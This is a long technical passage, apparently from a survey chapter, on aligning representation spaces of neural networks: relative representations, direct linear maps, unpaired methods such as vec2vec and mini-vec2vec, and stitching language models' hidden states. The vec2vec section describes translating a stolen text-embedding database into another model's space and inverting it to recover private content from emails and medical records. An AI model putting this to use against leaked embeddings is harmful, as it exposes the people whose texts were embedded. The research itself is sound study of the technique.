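In another experiment, they trained about 2,000 networks to classify scientific papers in Cora, a dataset of papers linked by citations. The networks differed in their random starts, depth, training time and other settings. Networks whose relative representations were more similar to those of one accurate reference network tended to be more accurate. Accuracy and similarity also rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.955 among networks that reached at least 50% accuracy. This fits the Anna Karenina picture, but a badly trained network would differ from a good one on almost any measure.

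### Joining networks without fitting a stitch

Two networks can be joined by training the receiver's upper part on relative vectors from its own lower part, then replacing that lower part with the source's. The source's lower part computes its relative vectors from the same anchors. Moschella and colleagues call this zero-shot stitching because nothing is trained after the swap.

The table compares ordinary and relative vectors before and after the swap. The numbers are F1 scores, which measure classification quality, with 100 being perfect.

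| Task and difference between the networks | Ordinary, own source | Ordinary, swapped | Relative, own source | Relative, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, different text models | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Encyclopedia topics, different text models | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Good or bad review, English to Spanish | 91.5 | 43.7 | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| Good or bad review, English to Japanese | 91.5 | 48.7 | 90.1 | 65.7 |
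| CIFAR-100 in 20 classes, two vision transformers | 93.2 | 6.2 | 91.9 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet in 1,000 classes, same two transformers | 80.9 | 0.1 | 78.9 | 44.7 |

The swapped networks do about as badly as guessing without the anchors, but with them they keep most of their performance on easy tasks. Their ImageNet score still falls by 34 points. The drops are largest when the receiver is built on RexNet, the only image model with more dimensions than there are anchors.

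The same method worked for autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. Averaged over four image datasets, swapping raised the reconstruction error from 2.8 to 8.2 with relative vectors, and from 1.6 to 101 with ordinary ones. Neither the autoencoders nor FastText and Word2Vec had a common ancestor, so shared ancestry cannot explain either result.

Zero-shot stitching also avoids a weakness of task-trained stitches, because the receiver's upper part isn't trained on the source's vectors and so can't learn to solve the task from them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the method's inventors, gives this as a reason to trust such tests more than stitches optimised for accuracy. But the tests can still mislead. Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks would probably pass if every anchor's colour matched its digit.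 A red image would then be close to the anchors showing a red 0 in the colour network, and an image of a 0 would be close to the same anchors in the shape network.

### Anchors are paired data

Relative representations don't need a fitted map, but both networks still have to process the same anchors, or anchors with the same meaning. For the reviews, Moschella and colleagues machine-translated English reviews into the other languages and used each review and its translation as a pair of anchors. Matching sentences from Wikipedia also worked, though French fell from 78.5 to 70.4. The anchors therefore don't have to come from the task, but someone has to know which ones correspond.

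The receiver also has to be trained on relative inputs, because an existing classifier is built for its own network's ordinary vectors and can't use a list of similarities. This training usually lowers accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell from 68.9 to 66.7 on CIFAR-100 and hardly changed on CIFAR-10. Functional compatibility requires that the original receiver could have used the source's information, and success with a newly trained receiver doesn't show that.

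### The case for fitting a map directly

Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, object that the anchors can be used to fit a map directly. Least squares fits the map in a single step, and the receiver needs no new training.

They tested this on autoencoders for handwritten digits, trained several times with the same architecture. The table gives the reconstruction error after transferring vectors from one training run to another. "Rigid" means a rotation or reflection with a shift. In the second-to-last column, only the decoder was trained on relative vectors, and in the last column, the whole autoencoder was trained on them.

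| Dimensions, anchors | No transfer | Rigid | Linear | Relative, new decoder | Relative, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 50 | 0.646 | 0.889 | 0.810 | 0.848 | 0.700 |
| 10, 50 | 0.514 | 0.705 | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.548 |
| 30, 300 | 0.483 | 0.536 | 0.494 | 0.548 | 0.504 |
| 50, 200 | 0.476 | 0.542 | 0.490 | 0.813 | 0.499 |
| 100, 300 | 0.473 | 0.517 | 0.478 | 0.496 | 0.495 |

The linear map always beats the rigid one, and it beats relative vectors with a new decoder. Training the whole autoencoder on relative vectors gives a lower error than the linear map in the two smallest settings and a slightly higher one in the rest. The poor result of 0.813 comes from one autoencoder that transferred badly under every method that assumes a rigid relation. It transferred well under a linear map, so it probably differed from the others by a stretch.

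Lähner and Moeller also transferred vectors between a convolutional autoencoder and one without convolutions. The linear map again worked best, but its error was still about three times that of the intact receiver. Relative vectors with a new decoder failed completely, and Lähner and Moeller suspect a bug in their code. They also describe the original method as using Euclidean distance, although it used cosine similarity, so their comparison may not test it fairly.

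Several of the inventors of relative representations reached a similar conclusion about direct maps. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) used anchors to fit maps between pretrained networks and left the receiving networks' classifiers unchanged. They used the Procrustes solution for the orthogonal map. The table gives average scores over many pairs of networks, with 1 being a perfect score.

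| Task | Own source | No map | Relative | Linear | Orthogonal | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 in 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Question types | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

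Direct maps did much better than relative representations on every task. The size of the gap depends on the set-up, since relative representations scored about 0.76 on question types in the original experiments, which used fewer text models.

An orthogonal map did better than a linear one in these tests, whereas Lähner and Moeller found that linear maps did better than rigid ones. The number of anchors probably explains part of the difference. Maiorca and colleagues used about as many anchors as dimensions, so least squares could fit the anchors almost exactly, including their noise. They fitted the affine map by gradient descent, which may have kept it from fitting the noise so closely. The kind of network also matters. When Maiorca and colleagues tested autoencoders with 500 dimensions and 1,000 anchors, the linear and affine maps came as close to the receiver's vectors as the orthogonal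 map or slightly closer, though the reconstructions were about equally good.

Direct maps even worked between text and images. Maiorca and colleagues fitted an orthogonal map on 2,000 news items, each with a text and a picture. Some classifiers trained on the pictures became more accurate when they received translated text vectors instead. The text presumably contains more information about an item's topic than the picture does, and the image classifiers could use it.

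### Other measures of similarity

Another answer to the objection is to keep the anchors but replace cosine similarity. Euclidean distance, for example, stays the same when a space is shifted as well as when it is rotated. *From Bricks to Bridges* (Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) compared four measures: cosine similarity, Euclidean distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and the largest such difference. No measure was best for all networks and datasets, even when the networks differed only in their random initialization.

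They therefore computed all four lists, passed each through a small trained layer and added the results. On Cora, the score after swapping was 0.77, compared with 0.53 for cosine similarity alone, and was no lower than the score of the unswapped networks. The gains on images and text were mostly small, and the combination sometimes did worse than a single measure. With RexNet as the source and a vision transformer as the receiver, it scored 0.45 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.50 for cosine alone.

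Lähner and Moeller point out that a general linear map can change all of these measures. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) found that the more the representations of CIFAR-10 images were stretched, the more their cosines and nearest neighbours changed, even though the network's function stayed the same.

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, propose a measure that does cancel linear differences:

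*s*(*u*, *v*) = (*u* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − μ)

Here μ is the average of a network's vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose an invertible matrix *A* and a shift *c* turn every vector *u* into *Au* + *c*. The shift cancels when we subtract the new average, and the covariance becomes *A*Σ*A*ᵀ. The new similarity is

(*u* − μ)ᵀ*A*ᵀ (*A*Σ*A*ᵀ)⁻¹ *A*(*v* − μ) = (*u* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − μ)

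so it equals the old one. In the earlier example, suppose the vectors average to zero and Σ is the identity matrix. The input (3, 4) then has similarities 3 and 4 to the two anchors. Stretching the first axis by 2 multiplies the variance along it by 4. The similarities become 6 × 2/4 = 3 and 4 × 1 = 4, as before.

Estimating μ and Σ requires no paired data, since each network uses only its own vectors. But as with least squares, dividing by the variance amplifies noise in directions with low variance. Svendsen and colleagues reduce this amplification by making Σ slightly more uniform, so the invariance is no longer exact.

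They also replaced single anchors with weighted averages of many inputs. The weights are the same in every network, and an affine map preserves weighted averages, so the averaged anchors still correspond across networks. The researchers learned the weights without using the network they later tested.

With 300 such anchors, an English review classifier scored 92.0 on vectors from a French model, compared with 68.6 for random anchors and cosine similarity. The French model's own classifier scored 93.8. A second test used four small language models, including GPT-2 and TinyLlama. The task was to take a sentence's relative vector from one model and find the same sentence among another model's relative vectors. Cosine similarity ranked the right sentence first in at most 10% of cases, compared with 82% to 96% for the new method. However, the sentences all came from templates, so this was a narrow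 test.

The proof of invariance doesn't fully explain these gains. With random anchors, the new measure often gave lower accuracy than cosine similarity, possibly because anchors near the average vector produce noisy coordinates. Only the combination of the new measure and learned anchors worked consistently. On CIFAR-100, this combination needed 5,000 to 10,000 paired inputs to approach its best performance. That many pairs would often be enough to fit a direct map too, but Svendsen and colleagues did not compare their method with one.

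### Distances measured through the decoder

Anchors have a clearer advantage when there are very few pairs. In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between an input and an anchor by how much the decoder's output changes along a straight line between their vectors. They take small steps along the line, decode each intermediate vector, and add up the differences between successive outputs. The sum approximates the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path between the two vectors when length is measured by change in the output.

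If the vectors of two autoencoders differ by an affine map and matching vectors decode into the same images, these distances are identical even when the vectors' coordinates differ. An affine map turns straight lines into straight lines, so both networks produce the same images along matching lines.

Yu and colleagues tested this with only five anchors. They matched each of 10,000 test images in one autoencoder to the image in the other with the most similar distances to the anchors, then fitted a linear map to these matches. The reconstructions were almost perfect, while those from a map fitted to the five anchors alone were poor. Here the anchors supplied the additional pairs that a direct fit needs.

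The results were more mixed for pretrained image models. These have no decoder that produces images, so Yu and colleagues measured distances through a trained classifier instead. Compared with cosine similarity, this raised the average stitching accuracy from 0.78 to 0.87 on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.96, but the mean reciprocal rank for finding the same image in another network fell from 0.13 to 0.05. The rank score probably fell because a classifier gives nearly the same output for different images of one class, so the distances hardly distinguish them.

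### One shared space or a map for each pair

Maiorca's thesis describes the choice between anchors and direct maps as a trade-off. Relative representations allow each network to be converted separately, but the receiver must be trained on the shared coordinates. A direct map works with existing receivers but must be fitted for each pair of networks. Ten networks form 90 ordered pairs, so a shared space becomes more attractive as the number of networks grows. For two given networks and a few thousand paired inputs, a direct map is usually the better choice.

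One can also convert relative vectors back into a receiver's ordinary coordinates. If the receiver's anchors span its whole space, a vector's cosines with those anchors determine its direction, which one can then solve for. Existing classifiers can then be used without retraining. In Maiorca's experiments, classifiers used this way were 3 to 20 percentage points less accurate than on their own networks.

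Researchers have used shared coordinates to combine the next-token probabilities of different language models and to reuse parts of reinforcement learning agents, according to *ReLATE* (2026). *ReLATE* itself aligns image and text models using anchors that are freely adjustable vectors, learned from paired images and texts. This version of the method therefore requires fitting, because the anchors are trained parameters, much like those of a stitch.

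All these methods rely on the two networks having learned related distinctions. Maiorca expects them to fail for networks trained on unrelated data or incompatible tasks, but no experiment in the thesis tests this. No theory yet predicts how large the alignment error will be for a given pair of networks.

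## Finding the map without paired examples

All the methods so far need at least a few inputs that both networks have processed. Suppose we have a million vectors from the source and a million from the receiver, computed from different texts. We then have to find a map that moves one cloud of vectors onto the other without knowing which vectors correspond.

Finding the map without paired examples is stronger evidence of common structure than a good paired fit. Each pair shows where one vector should go, so enough pairs determine the map whatever the shape of each network's cloud of vectors. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, explains that for orthogonal maps, exactly one rotation or reflection fits the pairs if the paired vectors span all *k* dimensions. A paired fit that works on new inputs shows that a map exists. Without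 pairs, the map must be inferred from the shape of the clouds, so both networks must also have arranged their data in the same distinctive shape.

### When the shape determines the map

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) states that the clouds determine a distance-preserving map only if the data have no symmetry, meaning that no distance-preserving map except the identity leaves the cloud unchanged. Vectors spread evenly over a sphere fail this condition because the cloud looks the same after any rotation. Concentrating the vectors around one point rules out some rotations but not those that keep that point fixed, which three clusters can rule out.

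A Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud has the same problem if arbitrary matrices are allowed, because a matrix can always stretch it until it is round, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation.

A larger sample doesn't remove a symmetry. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) match small sets of stimuli, such as colours, between representations. When they chose nine colours with as little symmetry as possible, catastrophic failures across 93 model representations fell from 75% to 2%, with the same models, matching method and number of colours.

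An unpaired search can therefore fail even when a rotation would match two networks perfectly, so failure is much less informative than success.

### Word vectors in two languages

Researchers first fitted linear maps between word vectors using paired examples. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately for each language and noticed that some groups of words, such as the numbers one to five, formed similar patterns in English and Spanish. They fitted a matrix on the 5,000 most frequent English words and their Spanish translations, and tested it on the next 1,000. With vectors trained on billions of words of news, the right translation came first for 53% of the words and in the top five for 75%. The matrix worked as well as neural network classifiers.

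In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) learned the map without a dictionary. Their method trains a matrix against a discriminator, a small network that classifies vectors as mapped source vectors or real target vectors. Training the matrix to increase the discriminator's errors moves the distribution of mapped vectors toward that of the target vectors. An extra step after each update keeps the matrix close to orthogonal.

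The result is only roughly right, so a second stage refines it. The method takes the most frequent words and keeps pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour after mapping. It uses these pairs as a dictionary to compute the Procrustes solution.

Nearest neighbours can mislead in many dimensions because some words, called hubs, are close to a great many others. Conneau and colleagues correct for this by scoring a mapped word *u* and a candidate translation *v* as

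score = 2 cos(*u*, *v*) − *r*(*u*) − *r*(*v*)

where *r* is a word's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high *r*, which lowers its score.

The table shows the percentage of English words for which the top-ranked word among 200,000 was a correct translation. All three columns use the corrected score.

| Target language | Paired, 5,000 words | Unpaired, discriminator only | Unpaired, refined |
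|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 77.8 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 18.6 | 28.2 |

For Spanish, French and German, the unpaired method slightly beat the paired one, probably because refinement can use more than 5,000 word pairs. Conneau and colleagues also tried matching only the averages and covariances of the two clouds. This simpler method failed, so the useful information lies in finer details of the clouds' shape.

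### Where unpaired word translation fails

All these vectors were trained on Wikipedia, whose editions cover similar topics, with the same algorithm. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) varied the text and the algorithm and added more languages. They compared the unpaired method with one that starts from words spelled the same in both languages, such as many names, and then applies the same refinement.

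| Language pair | Unpaired | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

The method failed almost completely for Greek, Finnish and Estonian, and a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words did not help. But starting from identically spelled words produced a usable matrix for all three languages, so a map existed and the method had failed to find it. The unpaired method also did reasonably well on these languages in about one run in ten. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude that the first rough alignment for pairs such as English and Japanese is too poor for refinement to improve.

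Differences in training also mattered. When the English and Spanish vectors came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, accuracy was close to zero. It was exactly zero when one language's vectors were trained with skip-gram, which predicts the surrounding words from a word, and the other's with CBOW, which predicts a word from its surroundings. Two unrelated networks often differ in both training data and training objective.

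Søgaard and colleagues also compared the two languages' networks of nearest neighbours, using a measure based on the eigenvalues of each network. This measure correlated with the success of the unpaired method at a magnitude of about 0.89. The dissimilar pairs also had lower accuracy when the method started from words identical in both languages, so a single matrix may fit them less well. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best matrix varies from one neighbourhood of the word space to another, so one matrix for the whole vocabulary is only an approximation.

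### How vec2vec works

Word lists are an easy case because most words on one list have a translation on the other. A stolen database of text embeddings may share no texts with the attacker's own collection. Jha and co-authors' vec2vec method handles this case by taking two sets of vectors from entirely different texts and learning to translate between the two embedding spaces in both directions.

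The translator consists of five small neural networks. Input adapters *A*₁ and *A*₂ bring each model's vectors into a shared space, a backbone *T* processes them there, and output adapters *B*₁ and *B*₂ lead back out. A source vector *u* becomes a receiver vector through

*F*₁(*u*) = *B*₂(*T*(*A*₁(*u*)))

and *F*₂ translates in the other direction. Using *B*₁ instead of *B*₂ returns the vector to its own space. All these networks contain nonlinear steps, so the translator can bend the space. Training combines four losses:

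- The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as in word translation. Some compare translated vectors with real ones, and others compare the two models' vectors inside the shared space.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared error when a vector enters the shared space and returns to its own model's space.
- The cycle-consistency loss is ‖*F*₂(*F*₁(*u*)) − *u*‖², the error after translating a vector to the other model and back, plus the same error for the receiver's vectors.
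- The distance-preserving loss penalises translations that change the pattern of dot products between texts.

The first three losses still allow a wrong map. Suppose texts about cricket and texts about tax form clusters of the same size and shape. A translator could swap the two clusters, then swap them back when translating back. The discriminators would not detect the swap, and both reconstructions would be perfect. But cricket would now be near accounting instead of football, which the distance-preserving loss would penalise.

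### Results of vec2vec

Jha and colleagues trained on two disjoint sets of one million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Their five text-embedding models gave 20 combinations of source and receiver. For each translated vector, they looked for the correct text among 8,192 candidates. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, compared with about 0.0001 for guessing.

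Three of the models (E5, GTE and Stella) all build on the pretrained model BERT, and their vectors already match well without translation. The other 14 combinations, which involve GTR or Granite, are therefore better evidence, and they cover the same range of accuracy. The table shows five of these 14, along with the same translators' results on medical records.

| Source → receiver | Cosine, Wikipedia | Top-1, Wikipedia | Cosine, medical | Top-1, medical |
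|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Granite → GTE | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Stella → GTR | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

On medical records, top-1 accuracy was below 0.30 for 11 of the 20 combinations, all with different backbones. Accuracy on tweets was much higher, from 0.53 to 1.00 among 800 candidates.

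The table also shows that cosine similarity can stay high when top-1 accuracy is low. From Granite to GTE, cosine similarity fell only from 0.87 to 0.85 on medical records, while top-1 accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.08. As a baseline, Jha and colleagues used optimal transport, a family of methods for matching two sets of points with the least total mismatch. They gave it both models' vectors for the same texts, in shuffled order. From Granite to GTE on the Wikipedia passages, its output had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct vectors but a top-1 accuracy of 0.00.

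The baseline returns weighted averages of many receiver vectors, which can be close to every text's vector without identifying any particular text. On medical records, the baseline reached 0.92 from Granite to GTE, again without finding the right texts. The medical vectors are probably crowded together, which makes the right one harder to pick out.

A stricter test is whether tools built for the receiver work on translated vectors. Jha and colleagues applied an existing method for reconstructing text from embeddings to translated vectors. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information from up to 80% of 50 sampled company emails, as judged by GPT-4o. Identifying diseases in medical records worked less well. With vectors translated from Granite to GTR, the ten closest disease descriptions included a correct one for 19% of records, compared with 88% for GTR's own vectors.

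### Unstable training

Training vec2vec often fails. For a pair of models with different backbones, only 3 of 15 runs reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.80 within a fixed number of training rounds, compared with 14 of 15 for a pair with the same backbone. The main results come from the best of several runs. Jha and colleagues do not explain how they chose it, and choosing by top-1 accuracy would require some paired texts.

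The instability also makes it hard to tell which parts of the method are necessary. From GTE to GTR, removing any one of the distance-preserving loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced top-1 accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00. But the paper's tally of trained models suggests that each variant was run only once, and if most runs fail anyway, one failure is weak evidence that the removed part is necessary.

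The method also needs a lot of data and computation. Top-1 accuracy from GTE to GTR was 0.01 with 10,000 GTE vectors and 0.81 with 50,000. A full training run usually took one to seven days on a GPU.

These results support the idea that the models have a common structure, but because the translator is nonlinear, they don't show that one matrix can translate between the models.

### A matrix without pairs

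*mini-vec2vec*, by Dar (2025), tests this directly by looking for a matrix that is nearly orthogonal. It uses no discriminators and works as follows:

1. Subtract each model's average vector and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Divide each cloud into 20 clusters and compute the cosine similarities between the cluster centres within each model. Then look for the pairing of centres that makes the two models' tables of similarities agree best.
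3. Repeat step 2 with 30 different random clusterings. Use the matched centres as anchors, so that each vector gets a relative representation of 30 × 20 = 600 cosines.
4. For each source vector, average the 50 receiver vectors with the most similar relative representations. This average stands in for the missing partner. Fit a rotation to these artificial pairs with the Procrustes formula.
5. Map the source vectors, average the 50 receiver vectors closest to each, and fit again. Repeat this 50 to 100 times, moving the matrix halfway towards the new solution each time.
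6. Make one last correction by matching 500 smaller clusters.

Step 2 uses the shape of the clouds in place of paired examples. Suppose the source has three clusters, for cooking, sport and law. The similarity is 0.5 between cooking and sport, 0.3 between sport and law, and 0.1 between cooking and law. In the receiver, clusters P and Q have a similarity of 0.28, Q and R 0.52, and P and R 0.12. The similarities agree best when cooking is matched to R, sport to Q and law to P. If all three similarities were equal, every pairing would fit equally well, and the symmetry problem would return.

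Dar tested the method on the same 20 combinations. The last column of the table is the cosine similarity after subtracting the average vectors, so it isn't comparable to the cosines for vec2vec.

| Source → receiver | vec2vec, top-1 | mini-vec2vec, top-1 | mini-vec2vec, mean rank | mini-vec2vec, centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Granite → GTE | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
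| Stella → GTR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.51 |

Across all 20, top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00. The method used 60,000 texts instead of two million. Of those, 8,192 were set aside for testing, which left about 26,000 for each model. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Results hardly varied over three runs, although the GTE and GTR pair often got stuck at an accuracy of about 0.90 until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30.

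This is good evidence for the linear claim, because a nearly rigid map found without any paired examples can identify a text among thousands when the models have different backbones. The nonlinear parts of vec2vec were evidently unnecessary for this task.

However, a centred cosine of 0.57 is far from perfect. For vectors of length 1, the share of the variation explained by a prediction with one overall scaling factor is the square of the average cosine, here about 32%. This share ranges from about 24% to 36% across the 14 combinations with different backbones. Identification still works because the centred vectors of unrelated texts are usually nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 stands out. Dar did not test whether a receiver could compute with the mapped vectors.

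Dar also used only Natural Questions, so we don't know whether the matrix would do better or worse than vec2vec on medical records. Neither Dar nor Jha and colleagues fitted a map on paired texts for comparison, so the remaining error could come from the missing pairs, from the restriction to near-rotations, or from real differences between the models.

### Images, speech and brain recordings

Two studies from 2026 provide a paired comparison. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) align pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture. Their method starts from a random rotation and adjusts it to maximise the average, over all combinations of a source vector and a receiver vector, of

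exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors and σ sets how close they must be to count. They repeated the search from 50 starting rotations and kept the one with the highest value. They then used it to stitch the two networks together.

| Dataset | Paired rotation | Unpaired rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% |

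These are accuracies of the stitched networks, so they measure functional compatibility, and hiding the pairing lowered them very little. But both searches used the same 1,024 images, which makes the unpaired search easier than it would be with different images. The classes may also form clusters that are easy to match. Narayanaswamy and colleagues often still needed anchors for more complex representations, such as word vectors or those of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

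Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied mini-vec2vec to brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They trained a separate encoder for each person to turn the scans into vectors, and fitted the rotations on photographs that only one person had seen. On 515 other photographs that everyone had seen, one person's translated vector identified the right photograph among another person's vectors 78% of the time. A rotation fitted on pairs reached 88%, and an unrestricted matrix 89%. Fitting without pairs therefore lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, and restricting the map to a rotation lowered it by about one. One of the three also helped to develop vec2vec, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

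Translation between different kinds of data is harder. With vec2vec, top-1 accuracy was 0.72 from CLIP's text vectors to Granite, but 0.00 from GTE to CLIP. Jha and colleagues also translated caption vectors from Granite, which handles only text, into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 images. The right image was among the first 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar work that finds a linear map between speech and text vectors using an adversarial step and a Procrustes-like refinement. The map works, but less well than one fitted on pairs.

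### Choosing a run without pairs

If both networks can be run on the same inputs, it is normally better to fit the map on pairs and reserve the unpaired search for testing whether the networks share structure. Without pairs, the main practical problem is recognising a good run, since the results of many of these methods depend on the starting point. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) mentions a method for word vectors that needed hundreds of starts.

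Several criteria for judging a candidate map need no paired examples. Conneau and colleagues used the map to translate the 10,000 most frequent words and averaged the cosine similarity between each word and its translation. This average tracked the true accuracy well. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the value that their search maximises. With three or more networks, one can check whether translating from the first to the third through the second gives the same result as translating directly. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used this check to choose among ten candidate rotations for each pair of people.

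None of these criteria guarantees that the map will work on other kinds of input. The vec2vec translators that failed on medical records had done well on Wikipedia passages, so even a small set of paired examples from the intended domain is worth collecting for a final test.

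## What linear maps carry between language models

Most of the linear maps so far joined image classifiers or translated vectors for search. Language models are a harder test because each token they write becomes part of the next input. If a mapped vector leads to one wrong token, the model has to continue from that mistake.

### Final hidden states

Linear identifiability suggests that an affine map could connect one language model's final representations to another's output head, the matrix that scores every possible next token.

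Gorbett and Jana began with classification, which is easier. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of one text-embedding model, fitted an affine map from a second model on the same training texts, and then gave the classifier the second model's mapped vectors for new texts. In sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points from about 99%. It fell more on harder tasks. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of a classifier trained on a Mistral model's vectors fell from 87.9% to 78.5% when it was given mapped vectors from Qwen.

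They then studied models that generate text. The source processes the prompt and computes its final vector, the map converts this vector, and the receiver's head, the only part of the receiver used, picks the next token. The source then processes the extended text, and the cycle repeats.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Guessing would score 25%.

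| Source → head | Source alone | Head's own model | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Llama3-8B → Llama3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |

A score near 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points. In another run of the same experiment, Llama's vectors with Qwen's head scored 58% instead of 48%.

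Gorbett and Jana describe an asymmetry where mapping from a strong model to a weak one works better than the reverse. Much of this follows from the design, because the source does all the computation except the last step, so the joined model can hardly do better than its source. Qwen scored 68% through the head of Gemma3-270M, a model that does no better than guessing on its own. This shows that a matrix can make Qwen's answer readable to another model's head, but it is little evidence about whether the two models compute the answer in similar ways.

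Writing whole answers is harder. Gorbett and Jana tested 34 pairs on 100 instructions, such as summarizing a paper, and had two other language models score the answers from 1 to 10. The best 11 pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7, while large models on their own scored about 6.5 to 7.1. On a five-point scale, human raters gave good pairs 3.0 and good single models 4.5. The next table shows some of the pairs. Tokenizer match is the fraction of tokens that agree, position by position, when both tokenizers split the same text.

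| Source → head | Tokenizer match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 4.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.93 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma3-27B | 0.23 | 1.31 |
| Llama3.2-1B → Llama3-8B | 1.00 | 1.83 |

Among 23 pairs of larger models, tokenizer match correlated with the score at 0.898. A connection makes sense because linear identifiability assumes that both models choose among the same outputs, which models with different tokenizers don't do. Different tokenizers also make the training pairs worse. Where the tokenizers split a text differently, Gorbett and Jana paired the receiver's token with the next source token to end, so the source model's input sometimes included a few more characters than the receiver's.

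But tokenizer match can't be the whole explanation. It is the same in both directions, yet Mistral-Nemo's vectors worked well with Qwen's head and Qwen's vectors failed with Mistral-Nemo's. Pairs that match almost perfectly succeed and pairs that match on less than a quarter of tokens fail, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Results are mixed for pairs that match on about two thirds of tokens.

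The source model's size also matters, since every pair with a source below two billion parameters scored under 2, even when the tokenizers were identical. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the source's limited capacity. However, Gemma3-270M scored 3.4 on its own and only about 1 through any other model's head, so the map must also have lost something the small model had.

### Why the middle layers scored 0%

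Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. When they joined the models a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the layers, accuracy on MMLU was 0% in both directions. One block before the end, accuracy was 67% when they mapped Qwen's vectors into Llama, but still 0% when they mapped Llama's into Qwen. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers and isn't evidence of shared reasoning.

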